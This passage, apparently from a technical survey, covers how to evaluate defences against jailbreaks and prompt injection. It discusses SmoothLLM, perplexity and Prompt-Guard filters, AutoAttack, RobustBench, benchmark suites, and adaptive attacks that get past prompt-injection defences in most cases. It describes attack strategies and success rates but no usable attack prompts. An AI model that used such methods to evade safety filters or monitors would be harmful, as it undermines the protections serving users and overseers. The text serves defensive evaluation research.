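### Defences designed around one attack

A defence can depend on a particular attack without being trained on examples of it. SmoothLLM, for instance, alters random characters in the prompt because GCG's strings stop working when a few of their characters change. In its developers' tests, altering 10% of characters reduced GCG's attack success rate to below 1%.

The August 2026 audit by Pratap and colleagues tested whether six such defences also stop semantic attacks. These are fluent messages, such as role-play scenarios, whose harmful purpose lies in their meaning and not in any part that a defence could remove. The researchers collected 100 of them from more than 40 public sources. The table covers the five defences for single messages and gives the average ASR over six language models:

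| Defence | What it does | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | Alters characters in several copies and takes a vote | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes the end of the message and checks what remains | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hides words and has the model fill them in | 10.7% |
| Semantic Smoothing | Paraphrases or summarises the message | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks text that a language model finds improbable | 11.5% |

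The judge, goals and models differ from those in the defences' original papers, so this table can't show how much of the drop from the published results is due to the new attacks. But the first row is a fair baseline within the audit, and no defence improves on it by more than 2.7 points.

The detailed results support unfamiliarity as the explanation. Before looking at the data, Pratap and colleagues predicted how each defence would behave if its assumption about attacks were false. For example, if a message has no harmful ending to remove, deleting more of it should make no difference. Erase-and-Check's ASR was 13.16% whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the message. The perplexity filter is meant to catch improbable text, and nearly 90% of GCG's strings exceed the perplexity threshold that the filter's developers found best. The filter flagged none of the fluent attacks at any of five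 settings. Its developers had warned that it would miss attacks written by people.

The averages combine very different results from the six models. Four models refused all 100 attacks without any defence, so nearly all the evidence of protection comes from the other two, Granite 4.1 and Phi-4. On Granite 4.1, Self-Denoised Smoothing cut the ASR from 56% to 28%. This drop is too large to be chance, so the defence sometimes helps against attacks that played no part in its design. On Phi-4, the measured ASR rose from 24% to 36%.

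The audit also concludes that defences can make models less safe, but the data support this less well. Its main example is Phi-4, whose ASR rose from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM (p ≈ 0.03). With 30 comparisons across models and defences, and no correction for their number, one or two results like this would be expected by chance. ASR also rose from 0% to 11% for DeepSeek-R1 with Erase-and-Check, and from 0% to 5% for Gemma 4 with the perplexity filter. As the audit describes them, these two defences can only block a message, not change what the model reads. Some other difference between the runs must therefore have caused these increases, and the larger one is nearly as big as Phi-4's.

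An earlier paper, *Representation Noising* (2024), makes it more plausible that such defences can do harm. It compared SmoothLLM and paraphrasing on 64 test cases from HarmBench. Both worked against GCG but generally made other attacks more successful. Altered or paraphrased prompts might keep their meaning but evade a model's refusal training, though neither study tests this explanation directly.

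The sixth defence monitors whole conversations and should raise an alarm when an attacker splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps. Its developers reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark. In the audit, it caught only 12% of 2,526 successful jailbreaks and raised false alarms in 15% of the other conversations. The 81-point gap can't be attributed to unfamiliar attacks alone, because the monitor was different too. Its developers had not specified how to combine evidence from successive messages, so Pratap and colleagues supplied their own rule and used a simple keyword check to score half of the conversations.

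### Attacks that start from the same prompts

Two attacks with different names and different developers may still be close relatives. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, tested 17 jailbreaks on up to nine language models and then added eight defences, most of them filters. They used one judge and the same 160 requests throughout. Some of the attacks start from seeds, which are jailbreak prompts that people have already written, and modify them automatically. The ASRs in this table are averages over the models:

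| Attack | Starts from seeds | No added defence | Prompt-Guard only | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | Yes | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | Yes | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| GPTFuzz | Yes | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| MasterKey | Yes | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | No | 57% | 12% | 2% |
| TAP | No | 65% | 59% | 19% |
| PAIR | No | 64% | 56% | 16% |
| DrAttack | No | 63% | 57% | 36% |

Prompt-Guard, a small filter from Meta, stopped almost every seed-based attack but had little effect on PAIR, TAP or DrAttack. An attack's strength against unfiltered models poorly predicted its success against the filters. LAA was the strongest attack without filters, but its ASR fell to zero with them. Chu and colleagues explain that prompts derived from a small set of seeds resemble one another and differ from ordinary messages, which makes them easy to detect. *SoK*, the 2026 survey of jailbreak robustness, likewise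 finds that many attacks reuse fixed patterns. GCG uses no seeds, but its strings are so unnatural that a perplexity filter alone reduced its ASR to 9%.

This comparison uses the same 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues later criticised, and many of them are harmless. A seed-based attack surrounds even a harmless question with a conspicuous jailbreak, so a filter will probably block it. PAIR may turn the same question into another ordinary-looking one, which a filter has no good reason to block. Some of the 16% to 36% that remains for PAIR, TAP and DrAttack may therefore be harmless questions that the filters rightly let through. This would not explain the whole difference between the two kinds of attack, but it would make the attacks that get past the filters look more dangerous than they are.

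Developers can mistake seed-based attacks for independent sources. Suppose the filter team tuned its filter on AutoDAN's prompts and tested it on GPTFuzz's. The two programs have different authors and methods, but if both start from the same popular role-play prompts, the filter could pass the test by recognising those prompts.

Models themselves may also have learned to recognise well-known jailbreaks. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared 19 attacks on 100 requests, using one judge and giving related attacks the same number of queries. Three old attacks that ask the model to play an unrestricted character succeeded on 95% to 100% of requests with Vicuna, an early open model, but on only 0% or 1% with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Requests with no jailbreak succeeded more often on those two models, at 7% and 5% respectively, so adding the old prompts made an attack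 less likely to work.

Luo and Han suggest that safety training against fixed characters protected the models from the famous prompts. That protection did not extend to SeqBreak, which disguises the request within a template and succeeded on 98% of requests with GPT-4o and 60% with Claude Sonnet 4. SeqBreak was allowed 36 queries per request instead of 5, but plain requests with the same allowance succeeded only 8% and 6% of the time, so the larger budget explains very little of the difference. Tests using only the famous prompts would have made both models look almost perfectly robust.

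### Leaving out whole datasets

A developer who wants to know how a detector will handle unfamiliar attacks can start by changing how they split the data. If they mix five jailbreak datasets and hold out a random fifth of the messages, they still have a same-source test, because the held-out messages come from the same five datasets as the training messages.

In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the team would tune the filter on four datasets, test it on the fifth, and repeat this until each dataset had been left out once. These invented results show how the two methods can differ:

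| Test | ASR |
|---|---|
| Random split of all five datasets | 1% |
| Dataset A left out | 0% |
| Dataset B left out | 3% |
| Dataset C left out | 4% |
| Dataset D left out | 5% |
| Dataset E left out | 38% |

The average ASR with one dataset left out is 10%, ten times the figure from the random split. This is a first estimate of R_out, the ASR on attacks unlike those used for tuning, but it is very imprecise because the sample is only five datasets. Treating them as random draws from all possible sources gives a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Adding more messages to each dataset would hardly reduce this, just as adding cases does not remove variation between seeds. The individual results are more useful than the average because they show that the filter has a serious weakness against whatever is different about dataset E.

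The team should also leave out whole datasets of harmless messages and report how many of those messages the filter blocks. If all the attacks come from some datasets and all the harmless messages from others, a filter can score well by learning differences in length or formatting that are unrelated to harm. Without this check, the team could also report an ASR of 0% on dataset E for a filter that blocks every unfamiliar message.

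Separate datasets are not necessarily independent, as the seed-based attacks show. If datasets A to D all contain variations on the same few role-play prompts, leaving out one of them still leaves three similar datasets in the tuning data, so low results on those four are weak evidence about new attacks. The team should trace where each dataset's prompts came from and leave out related datasets together. In this example, the team would tune on dataset E alone and test on the other four, then do the reverse. The test would then have only two independent sources, even though it uses five datasets.

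## Independent attacks from standard suites, and their limits

Leaving out a dataset tests a filter on attacks that its developers collected but did not tune on. A standard suite goes further, because outsiders choose the contents and many groups use them under common rules. Suites differ, however, in how much of the attack they supply:

| What the suite supplies | What the tester still has to do | Example |
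|---|---|---|
| Attack goals only | Choose the attacks and run them | AdvBench's 520 harmful requests |
| Fixed attack inputs | Send them to the system and judge the responses | AgentDojo's standard injection message |
| Attack programs | Run them afresh on each defence | AutoAttack |

If the filter team took its requests from AdvBench and disguised them with its own generator, it would have independent goals but same-source attacks. Fixed inputs take little computing and can be used to test every defence, but they can't change in response to the defence. A program can build new attacks for each defence, but this takes more computing.

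### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed the best-known attack program after researchers had broken many published image defences. Some of those defences' developers had tried to follow the testing guide by Carlini and colleagues and still overestimated their robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame this on attacks that a tester has to adjust by hand for each defence. Their program, AutoAttack, needs no adjustment. It combines four attacks:

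- Auto-PGD with the usual loss function.
- Auto-PGD with a new loss function, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, also aimed at nine wrong labels.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the classifier's outputs and makes up to 5,000 queries per picture.

The last attack can find damaging changes even when a defence masks its gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed on, so the final robust accuracy is the share of images that withstood all four.

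Ordinary PGD takes steps of a fixed size that the tester chooses. Auto-PGD starts with large steps and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the search has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image found so far.

The new loss function deals with overconfident classifiers. A classifier gives each label a score, z, and chooses the label with the highest. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of its choices, but it can reduce the gradient of the usual loss to zero and leave PGD with nothing to follow. Croce and Hein's loss divides one difference between scores by another, so multiplying them all has no effect:

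loss = −(z of the correct label − highest z of any other label) ÷ (highest z − third-highest z)

If the correct label scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying all three scores by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5.

Across 43 image classifiers, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under a well-tuned version of ordinary PGD with the usual loss. It was 54.0% under Auto-PGD with the same loss, and 48.5% under Auto-PGD with the new loss. On average, changing the loss therefore lowered measured accuracy more than improving the steps did.

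Croce and Hein then ran the full program on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 classifiers.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of why several attacks are better than one. One defence had a robust accuracy of 32.3% when its developers tested it with PGD. Auto-PGD reduced this to 8.2%, and FAB to 0.7%.

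### RobustBench and the defences it leaves out

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it as the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets fixed limits for the attacker. On CIFAR-10, for example, no pixel may change by more than 8 steps on the 256-step scale. The organisers run the test themselves instead of accepting the developers' figures.

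They admit only classifiers that meet three conditions:

- The gradient is not zero in general.
- The same picture always gets the same result.
- The classifier does not run an optimisation procedure each time it labels a picture.

Thermometer encoding and the randomised defences described earlier would fail these conditions. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences often block standard attacks without becoming much more robust, and that no standard attack tests them reliably. If an excluded defence has high robust accuracy under AutoAttack, it may only be blocking the attack. A place on the leaderboard is therefore better evidence of robustness than an excluded defence's AutoAttack score.

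Croce and colleagues don't treat AutoAttack's result as final, even for classifiers admitted to the leaderboard. The program displays a warning when its result may be unreliable, and the leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has achieved. The top classifier in the 2021 leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% in this column, a difference of two images in 10,000.

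### Four suites for language models

No single leaderboard for language models has the same standing. *SoK* describes jailbreak evaluation as fragmented and often lacking standard benchmarks or reproducible protocols. Three of the best-known suites are HarmBench, JailbreakBench and AgentDojo. A newer one comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs shared AI benchmarks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues published the suite's first full results in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* in October 2026.

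| Suite | Goals | Source of the attacks | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 harmful requests | 16 attacks from earlier research, several of them run afresh on each model | Specialised classifier |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful requests | Open collection of attack prompts | Language model |
| AgentDojo | 27 injected tasks, crossed with 97 user tasks in the original version | Fixed message templates | Automatic check of whether the agent carried out the injected task |
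| MLCommons v1.0 | 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories | 12 known attacks, of which 11 count towards the results | Group of language models |

The MLCommons suite has a paired baseline. Maple and colleagues send each request to a system in its plain form and again in disguised forms, then calculate

resilience gap = unsafe responses under attack (%) − unsafe responses without attack (%)

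Across eight openly available models, 11.08% of responses were unsafe without an attack and 18.65% were unsafe under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. Reporting only the ASR of 18.65% would have greatly overstated how many unsafe responses the attacks caused. The baseline here keeps the defence in place and removes the attack, whereas the share of successes removed, used earlier to compare attacks, needs a baseline with the attack but no defence.

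The average gap combines very different results. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, so the average for the five larger ones must have been close to zero. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one. Results also differed by category: the unsafe rate for violent crimes rose from 1.56% (only 3 of 192 responses) to 16.67%, while the rate for sexual content fell from 20.31% to 17.67%.

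Maple and colleagues tried about 12,000 candidate requests on 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. From these they favoured requests that most models handled safely, which left more safe behaviour for an attack to undermine. Because of this selection, the baseline doesn't estimate how often ordinary users receive unsafe answers.

The judge is a larger problem. When Maple and colleagues compared it with human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. These error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because even a perfectly safe system would then have an unsafe rate of 37.9%, about twice the average measured under attack. The human-labelled responses were probably harder to judge than most, so their error rates can't be used to correct the benchmark scores. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the unsafe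 rates as precise estimates. They rely on comparisons between systems, but acknowledge that the judge may make more errors on some systems than on others.

### What independence adds

Developers who choose the attacks used to test their own defence may unintentionally choose ones it handles well. The AutoAttack results suggest that this is common. The developers of those 50 or so classifiers had tested them, often with PGD, but AutoAttack nearly always left a lower robust accuracy than the attacks they had chosen.

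Testing models under the same conditions also makes comparisons fairer. HarmBench tested Llama 2 and R2D2, the defence trained on a single attack, with the same requests, attacks and judge. It could therefore show that R2D2 was more robust than Llama 2 to that attack but less robust to another. Comparing figures from two developers' own papers could not have shown this.

The advantage disappears when people compare figures across suites, or across versions of one suite. The gap for text systems was 19.8 points in the first version of the MLCommons benchmark and is 7.57 in the current one. Maple and colleagues warn that the smaller gap does not show that models have become safer, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed.

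Suppose the filter team runs its filter on one of these suites and no attack succeeds. To conclude that the filter is robust, the team must assume that the attacks are new to the filter, suit the system under test, and are strong enough to find a weakness if one exists. It must also assume that real attackers could not do better by studying the filter.

### Attacks the defence has already met

An outside attack stops being independent once it enters the data used to build the defence. Suppose a suite has 100 attacks, and 40 of them were in the filter's tuning data. If the filter blocks all 40 and lets through 12 of the other 60, the measured ASR is 12%, but the ASR on unfamiliar attacks is 20%, and readers can't detect the overlap from the overall score.

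Developers can tune a defence to a test suite without intending to cheat. Suites borrow from one another (45 of JailbreakBench's 100 requests come from other sources), so a developer can avoid one suite and still tune on part of it. Repeated testing has a similar effect. If a developer tries ten versions of a defence on AutoAttack and keeps the best, that choice depends on AutoAttack even though none of its attacks were in the training data. Croce and colleagues invite outside attacks on the leaderboard's entries partly to guard against this.

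Maple and colleagues publish the kinds of attack they use but keep the prompts, exact methods and judge models secret. They argue that developers can train against published prompts and tune against a known judge, which improves scores without improving robustness. Secrecy makes the results harder to check, so they offer authorised reviewers controlled access to the evidence. The attacks are only partly secret in this version, because the 264 requests come from a public practice set and only their disguised forms are private.

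The attacks can also depend on the system under test. Maple and colleagues intended to exclude every model that had helped to create an attack, but later found that one attack had used the same model as one of the tested systems. They had also used that model when choosing the attacks' settings. They kept that system's result but warned that its resilience gap may be too high. This kind of overlap makes a defence look weaker, the opposite effect of contaminated training data.

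### Old attacks and attacks made for other models

Attacks lose strength as developers train newer models against them. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the success rates reported in the attacks' original papers. One reason they give is that some of the attacks are several years old and were first tested on models that were easier to break. They add that attacks developed on one model may not work on another, and that researchers define success differently.

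Attacks can also fail often because the system does not understand them. Some jailbreaks disguise a request in a code or an unusual format, and a model that can't decode it will give a harmless answer for reasons unrelated to safety. In the MLCommons results, attacks based on encodings produced unsafe responses between 12% and 15% of the time, compared with 35.7% for role-play and templates. Maple and colleagues suggest that some of this difference may be due to models failing to decode the requests. If so, a more capable model with the same safety training could be less robust to these attacks.

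The same uncertainty applies to the models that gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. They may have recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand them, or answered in disguised forms that the judge could not read. Maple and colleagues say their results can't distinguish between these explanations. A system could also get a low ASR by refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak, so testers should also report how useful it remains.

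### Planting a weakness to test the attack

An attack can be new to the defence and suited to the system but still too weak to find anything. Zimmermann and colleagues devised a check for image classifiers called the binarization test. It plants a weakness in the defence and measures whether the attack can find it. For each test picture, the tester does the following:

1. Keep the part of the classifier that turns pictures into features, and remove the final layer that turns features into labels.
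2. Make random altered versions of the picture, some well inside the permitted limit and others exactly at it.
3. Train a new final layer that separates the two groups perfectly. The original picture and the versions inside the limit get one label, and the versions at the limit get the other.
4. Run the original attack on this modified classifier.

Every version of a picture at the limit of permitted change now gets a different label, so a good attack should find at least one. The attack's score is the share of pictures on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They also run a random search with about the same number of tries. If the random search does as well as the attack, either the planted weakness was too easy to find or the attack was poor.

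They applied the test to 13 published defences, all of which have now been broken. The developers' original attacks failed the test for 11 of them, including two defences that had not been broken before. For one of these two, the original attack found the planted weakness on only 4% of pictures. The researchers traced this to a bug that changed the classifier's behaviour during the attack. Once they fixed the bug and gave the attack more steps, it found the weakness on every picture, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from a claimed 60% to 1% or less. The other defence used a detector that its developers' attack did not account for. Accounting for the detector reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

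Two flawed evaluations passed the test, so passing does not prove that an evaluation is sound. In one, the attack pushed each picture away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The modified classifier makes no mistakes, so the test could not expose this flaw in the attack. In the other, the planted weakness was so easy to find that random search succeeded over 75% of the time.

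An attack may also break a defence despite failing the test, as four of the improved attacks did, including two from AutoAttack's own collection. If these attacks had not broken the defences, that result would not have been enough to support a claim of robustness. Developers who use a standard attack therefore still need to check that it works on their defence.

The procedure requires a clear limit on the attacker and a final layer that the tester can replace, so it doesn't carry over directly to language models. The filter team could adapt the idea by building a copy of its filter that ignores one kind of disguise, then checking whether the suite exposes the gap. A suite of fixed inputs could expose it only if it already contained that disguise.

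### When attackers study the defence

The largest recent test contradicts the assumption that real attackers can't improve on the suite. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences for language models with methods that adapt to the defence. For prompt injection, they used 80 cases from AgentDojo, which they say comes only with static attacks. An automated search sent messages to the defended system and tried to improve the messages based on the results, up to 800 times per case.

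Two of the defences work through prompting. Spotlighting marks part of the text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted material, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. In Nasr and colleagues' summary, the attack success rate against these two rose from as low as 1% on AgentDojo's static attacks to above 95% under adaptive search. The rate against MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injection, rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

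The detailed results, for models current in 2025, are more informative:

| Model | Added defence | ASR, static attack | ASR, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 35% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | None | 5% | 96% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | Spotlighting | 1% | 99% |
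| MetaSecAlign 70B | Prompt sandwiching | 4% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Prompt sandwiching | 0% | 69% |

MetaSecAlign's training cut the static attack's successes against Llama by 86%, but the search's by only 4%. A developer who tested only with the static attack would have greatly overestimated how much the training helped against an attacker who can adapt.

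Spotlighting never showed such an improvement in the first place. Its 1% ASR was measured in combination with MetaSecAlign, which had an ASR of only 5% without Spotlighting. The difference is about three cases out of 80, which could easily be chance. On Gemini, Spotlighting lowered the static ASR by just 2 points.

A static suite can become useless for a newer model, as happened with GPT-5 Mini. The standard attack never succeeded, even without an added defence, so it could not be used to test whether any defence helped. The search succeeded in 75% of cases without an added defence and 47% with Spotlighting. The 47% doesn't fit the summary of "above 95%", and the drop doesn't fit Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that the prompting defences added no robustness. But they ran the search only once per case and say that its results vary a lot between runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

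Jailbreak defences did no better. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning reached a 100% attack success rate on HarmBench requests against Circuit Breakers, a model trained to resist jailbreaks.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 combinations of defence and model that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because it counts a success by any participant but only a single run of the search. Three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The 29 combinations also cover few distinct attack goals, since the competition tested each defence on one pair of tasks, repeated across several models.

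### How to read the adaptive results

The ASRs do not rank the defences, as Nasr and colleagues point out. They chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence and followed the benchmark in that defence's original paper. The difference between an ASR of 71% for one defence and 95% for another may partly reflect how well the attack suited each.

The figures do not estimate everyday risk either. The search had access to the system's response to each message, whereas someone who sends a malicious email to a stranger's assistant usually sees no response. Individual attempts in the competition also rarely succeeded. Against the MELON defence, for example, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any model, though a crowd can still beat such a defence by making many attempts.

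Few real attackers may have the budget for the reinforcement-learning attacks, which used 32 sessions of five attempts for each case and also required training an attacker model. Budget is less of an obstacle for the search. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with either prompting defence, the median successful search needed only 14 queries. An attacker with an account on the same service could run these in private before sending anything to a victim.

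The choice of defences also limits the conclusion. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted material, because the injections would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen cases. They say such designs work only for some tasks and make the agent less useful. Still, their results are evidence about defences that rely on prompts, training, filters and hidden checks, not about every way of protecting an agent.

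Despite these objections, a single successful permitted attack still disproves a claim of worst-case robustness. The static score may still support a narrower claim about unsophisticated attackers, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters have some practical value against such attackers.

### The search for an AutoAttack for language models

A strong attack program that anyone could run unchanged would remove some of these difficulties. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (June 2026) argues that language models still have no equivalent of AutoAttack and proposes one called IHO. IHO trains a language model to write attacks, using a judge's scores of the target's answers, and needs no access to the target's internal workings.

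The researchers trained IHO on 60 JailbreakBench requests and tested it on the other 40, allowing every attack in the table up to 512 attempts per request. The targets were versions of Llama 3 8B:

| Target | ASR with IHO | Highest ASR of any other attack |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 80% | 72% |
| Circuit Breakers | 72% | 25% |
| Circuit Breakers and a filter | 57% | 20% |
| Latent adversarial training | 45% | 38% |
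| Continuous adversarial training | 53% | 45% |

The improvement against Circuit Breakers is too large to be due to chance, but in the three rows where IHO leads by 7 or 8 points, the difference is only about three requests out of 40.

IHO also learns from the judge that scores it, so it may learn to exploit that judge's mistakes. To check, one of the paper's authors labelled a sample of the answers the judge had marked harmful, without knowing which attack had produced them. Automatic judging had overstated attack success rates by up to 213%. With the rates corrected, IHO still did better than the method it was built on, though by a smaller margin against Circuit Breakers.

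The paper argues convincingly that the field lacks a standard attack, but less convincingly that IHO can serve as one. AutoAttack became a standard for classifiers by lowering the published robust accuracy of nearly all of the more than 50 defended models it was tested on. IHO has been tested on only nine targets, including one commercial system. An attacker trained with IHO on one model also works poorly on models that are much more or less robust, so testers may have to retrain it for each defence.

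Results on Circuit Breakers suggest that IHO can miss many successful attacks. Its ASR was 62% on the training requests and 72% on the new ones, whereas Nasr and colleagues reached 100%. The requests, judges and budgets differed, so the gap does not measure how much IHO missed, but a developer cannot assume that a model is safe on the requests where IHO failed.

A standard attack is also harder to build for language models than for image classifiers. AutoAttack changes each pixel by no more than a fixed limit and succeeds when the classifier gives the wrong label. A jailbreak can be any text, and a judge has to decide whether it worked. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that passing it was enough. It would be sensible to use IHO the same way. Nasr and colleagues add that developers should not make beating automated attacks their goal.

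## Separating the effects in one evaluation

Suppose the filter team, after seeing 0 successes in 60 cases, runs a second test with 60 attacks from a generator that was not used to build the filter. If 18 of these attacks succeed, the ASR is 30%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 20% to 43%, whereas the upper bound from the first test was 4.9%.

The two results don't contradict each other, because 4.9% is an upper limit on the filter's ASR for attacks from the team's own generator, while 30% is an estimate for attacks from another generator. A confidence interval accounts for chance in which attacks the team drew from a source, but not for a change of source. Using 99.9% confidence instead of 95% would raise the first limit only to 10.9%. If real attacks were an even mix of the two kinds, the filter's ASR in use would be about 15%.

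Chance is a poor explanation for the gap. If all 120 attacks had come from one population, a split as uneven as 0 and 18 would occur about twice in a million tests. But the second generator may write stronger attacks, or the tests may have differed in some other way, so the team has to change one thing at a time to find the cause.

### A crossed design

In a crossed design, every attack source faces the same conditions, with and without the defence:

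1. Draw the attack goals from the population that the claim covers, leaving out any goals used in tuning.
2. Have every source attack every goal, with the same number of attempts and seeds.
3. Run the attacks on the defended system and on the same system without the defence.
4. Score every response with one judge, without telling it which source or system produced the response.
5. Record the outcome for each goal, then compare the ASRs.

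The team can then isolate each choice:

| What changes | What a difference in ASR shows |
|---|---|
| Source, without the defence | One source's attacks are stronger |
| Defence on or off, same source | The defence affects attacks from that source |
| Source, with the defence | Attack strength and the defence's protection, mixed together |
| Seed, same goals | Luck in whichever step the seed controls |
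| Number of attempts | The effect of repetition |
| Judge, same responses | The judges disagree |

The third row is all the filter team has so far.

Changing the dataset does not necessarily change the attack source. *LocalAlign* (2026), a paper on a defence against prompt injection, tests on six datasets besides those used in training. These datasets change the tasks and the text around an attack, but the paper lists the same attack methods for all of them. Attacks from different sources can also share a less obvious feature. Beyer and colleagues point out that many attacks push a model towards the same opening words, such as "Sure, here". A defence trained against those words may resist several attacks with different names and still fail against one that doesn't rely on them.

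Everything else about the two systems should match, including details that look trivial. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on one Llama model with slightly different software settings, the ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system message (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) lowered the ASR to 47%. A team that omitted this message from only one system could mistake the difference for an effect of the defence.

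The team can test the undefended and defended systems on the same fixed attack inputs, but it has to run an adaptive attack from scratch on each, with the same budget. If the team developed its attacks only on the undefended system, part of the fall in attack success rate (ASR) on the defended system would come from using attacks that weren't designed for it.

Using one judge throughout doesn't guarantee that its errors cancel. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

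expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time on two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured ASRs are nevertheless 46% and 60%. This happens if, for instance, TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% on one system but 90% and 30% on the other.

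Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on over five million responses and found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. They suggest checking about 100 responses for each new attack or defence. The filter team should spread this check across all combinations of source and system. The team could also add the judge as a factor in the design. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), for example, crosses two attacks with two models and compares eight evaluators on the 2,080 responses.

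### A full table for the filter

Suppose the team runs the crossed test on 60 goals with one attempt per goal and gets the same two scores with the filter on. It also sends the plain requests with no attack:

| Attack source | ASR without filter | ASR with filter | Fall | Share of successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 60 (5%) | 0 of 60 (0%) | 5 points | 100% |
| Team's own generator | 42 of 60 (70%) | 0 of 60 (0%) | 70 points | 100% |
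| Independent generator | 45 of 60 (75%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 45 points | 60% |

The chatbot refuses nearly all the plain requests, so most of the successes in the other rows come from the attacks. The difference between the falls is 70 − 45 = 25 points. The gap between the two generators with the filter on therefore splits into two parts:

30 points = 5 points (gap without the filter) + 25 points (difference between the falls)

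The independent attacks were slightly stronger to begin with, but most of the gap arises because the filter protects less well against them.

These conclusions depend on how often the attacks succeeded without the filter. If the team's own generator had succeeded on only 3 goals without the filter, its 0 in 60 with the filter would have been almost no evidence that the filter worked, because there would have been so few successes to prevent. If the independent attacks had succeeded on only 18 goals without the filter, their 18 successes with it would have meant that the filter gave no protection against them.

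The uncertainty in the difference between the falls depends on which goals the filter protected. Say it stopped both generators' attacks on 20 goals, only its own generator's on 22, only the independent generator's on 7, and neither on the remaining 11. If it caused no new successes, the standard error is

SE = √[((22 + 7)/60 − 0.25²) ÷ 60] ≈ 8.4 points

The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 to 41 points, so sixty goals are enough to show that the filter favours its own generator but too few to measure precisely by how much. With more sources, seeds and systems, a team can fit one statistical model to all the results. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses such models to estimate how hard each test item is and where the variation comes from.

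Falls in percentage points can mislead when the undefended scores differ a lot. If the team's own attacks had started at 45% instead of 70%, both falls would have been 45 points and the difference between them zero, although the filter would still have stopped all of the team's successful attacks and 60% of the other generator's. Publishing each source's scores with and without the defence lets readers calculate either the fall in points or the percentage of successful attacks stopped.

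The team must also report how many harmless messages the filter blocks. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) similarly measures both the ASR and how often AI agents complete the user's task with and without an attack.

### Dividing a fixed budget

If the team can afford 1,200 runs, the best way to divide them depends on the question. A comparison of two attack sources needs the full crossed design, with 300 runs for each combination of source and system. A comparison of two defences needs far fewer undefended runs, because the undefended score U cancels out. If A and B are the ASRs with the two defences, the difference between their falls is

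(U − A) − (U − B) = B − A

A few undefended runs are still worthwhile to confirm that the attacks work, but nearly all of the 1,200 runs can be used to test the two defences, which gives each defence about 300 runs per source.

To compare two ways of tuning a filter, the team also needs several copies of each, tuned with different seeds. The next table applies the variance formula for cases and seeds to the difference between two tuning methods. It assumes standard deviations of 0.30 between goals, 0.06 between pairs of copies, and 0.40 for everything else. The last column gives the 95% upper limit on the ASR of one deployed copy if none of the attacks on it succeeds.

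| How each source's 300 runs per defence are divided | Standard error of the comparison | Upper limit for the deployed copy |
|---|---|---|
| 300 goals on one copy | 6.7 points | 1.0% |
| 300 goals shared out among three copies | 4.5 points | 3.0% |
| The same 100 goals on each of three copies | 5.1 points | 3.0% |
| The same 30 goals on each of ten copies | 6.2 points | 9.5% |

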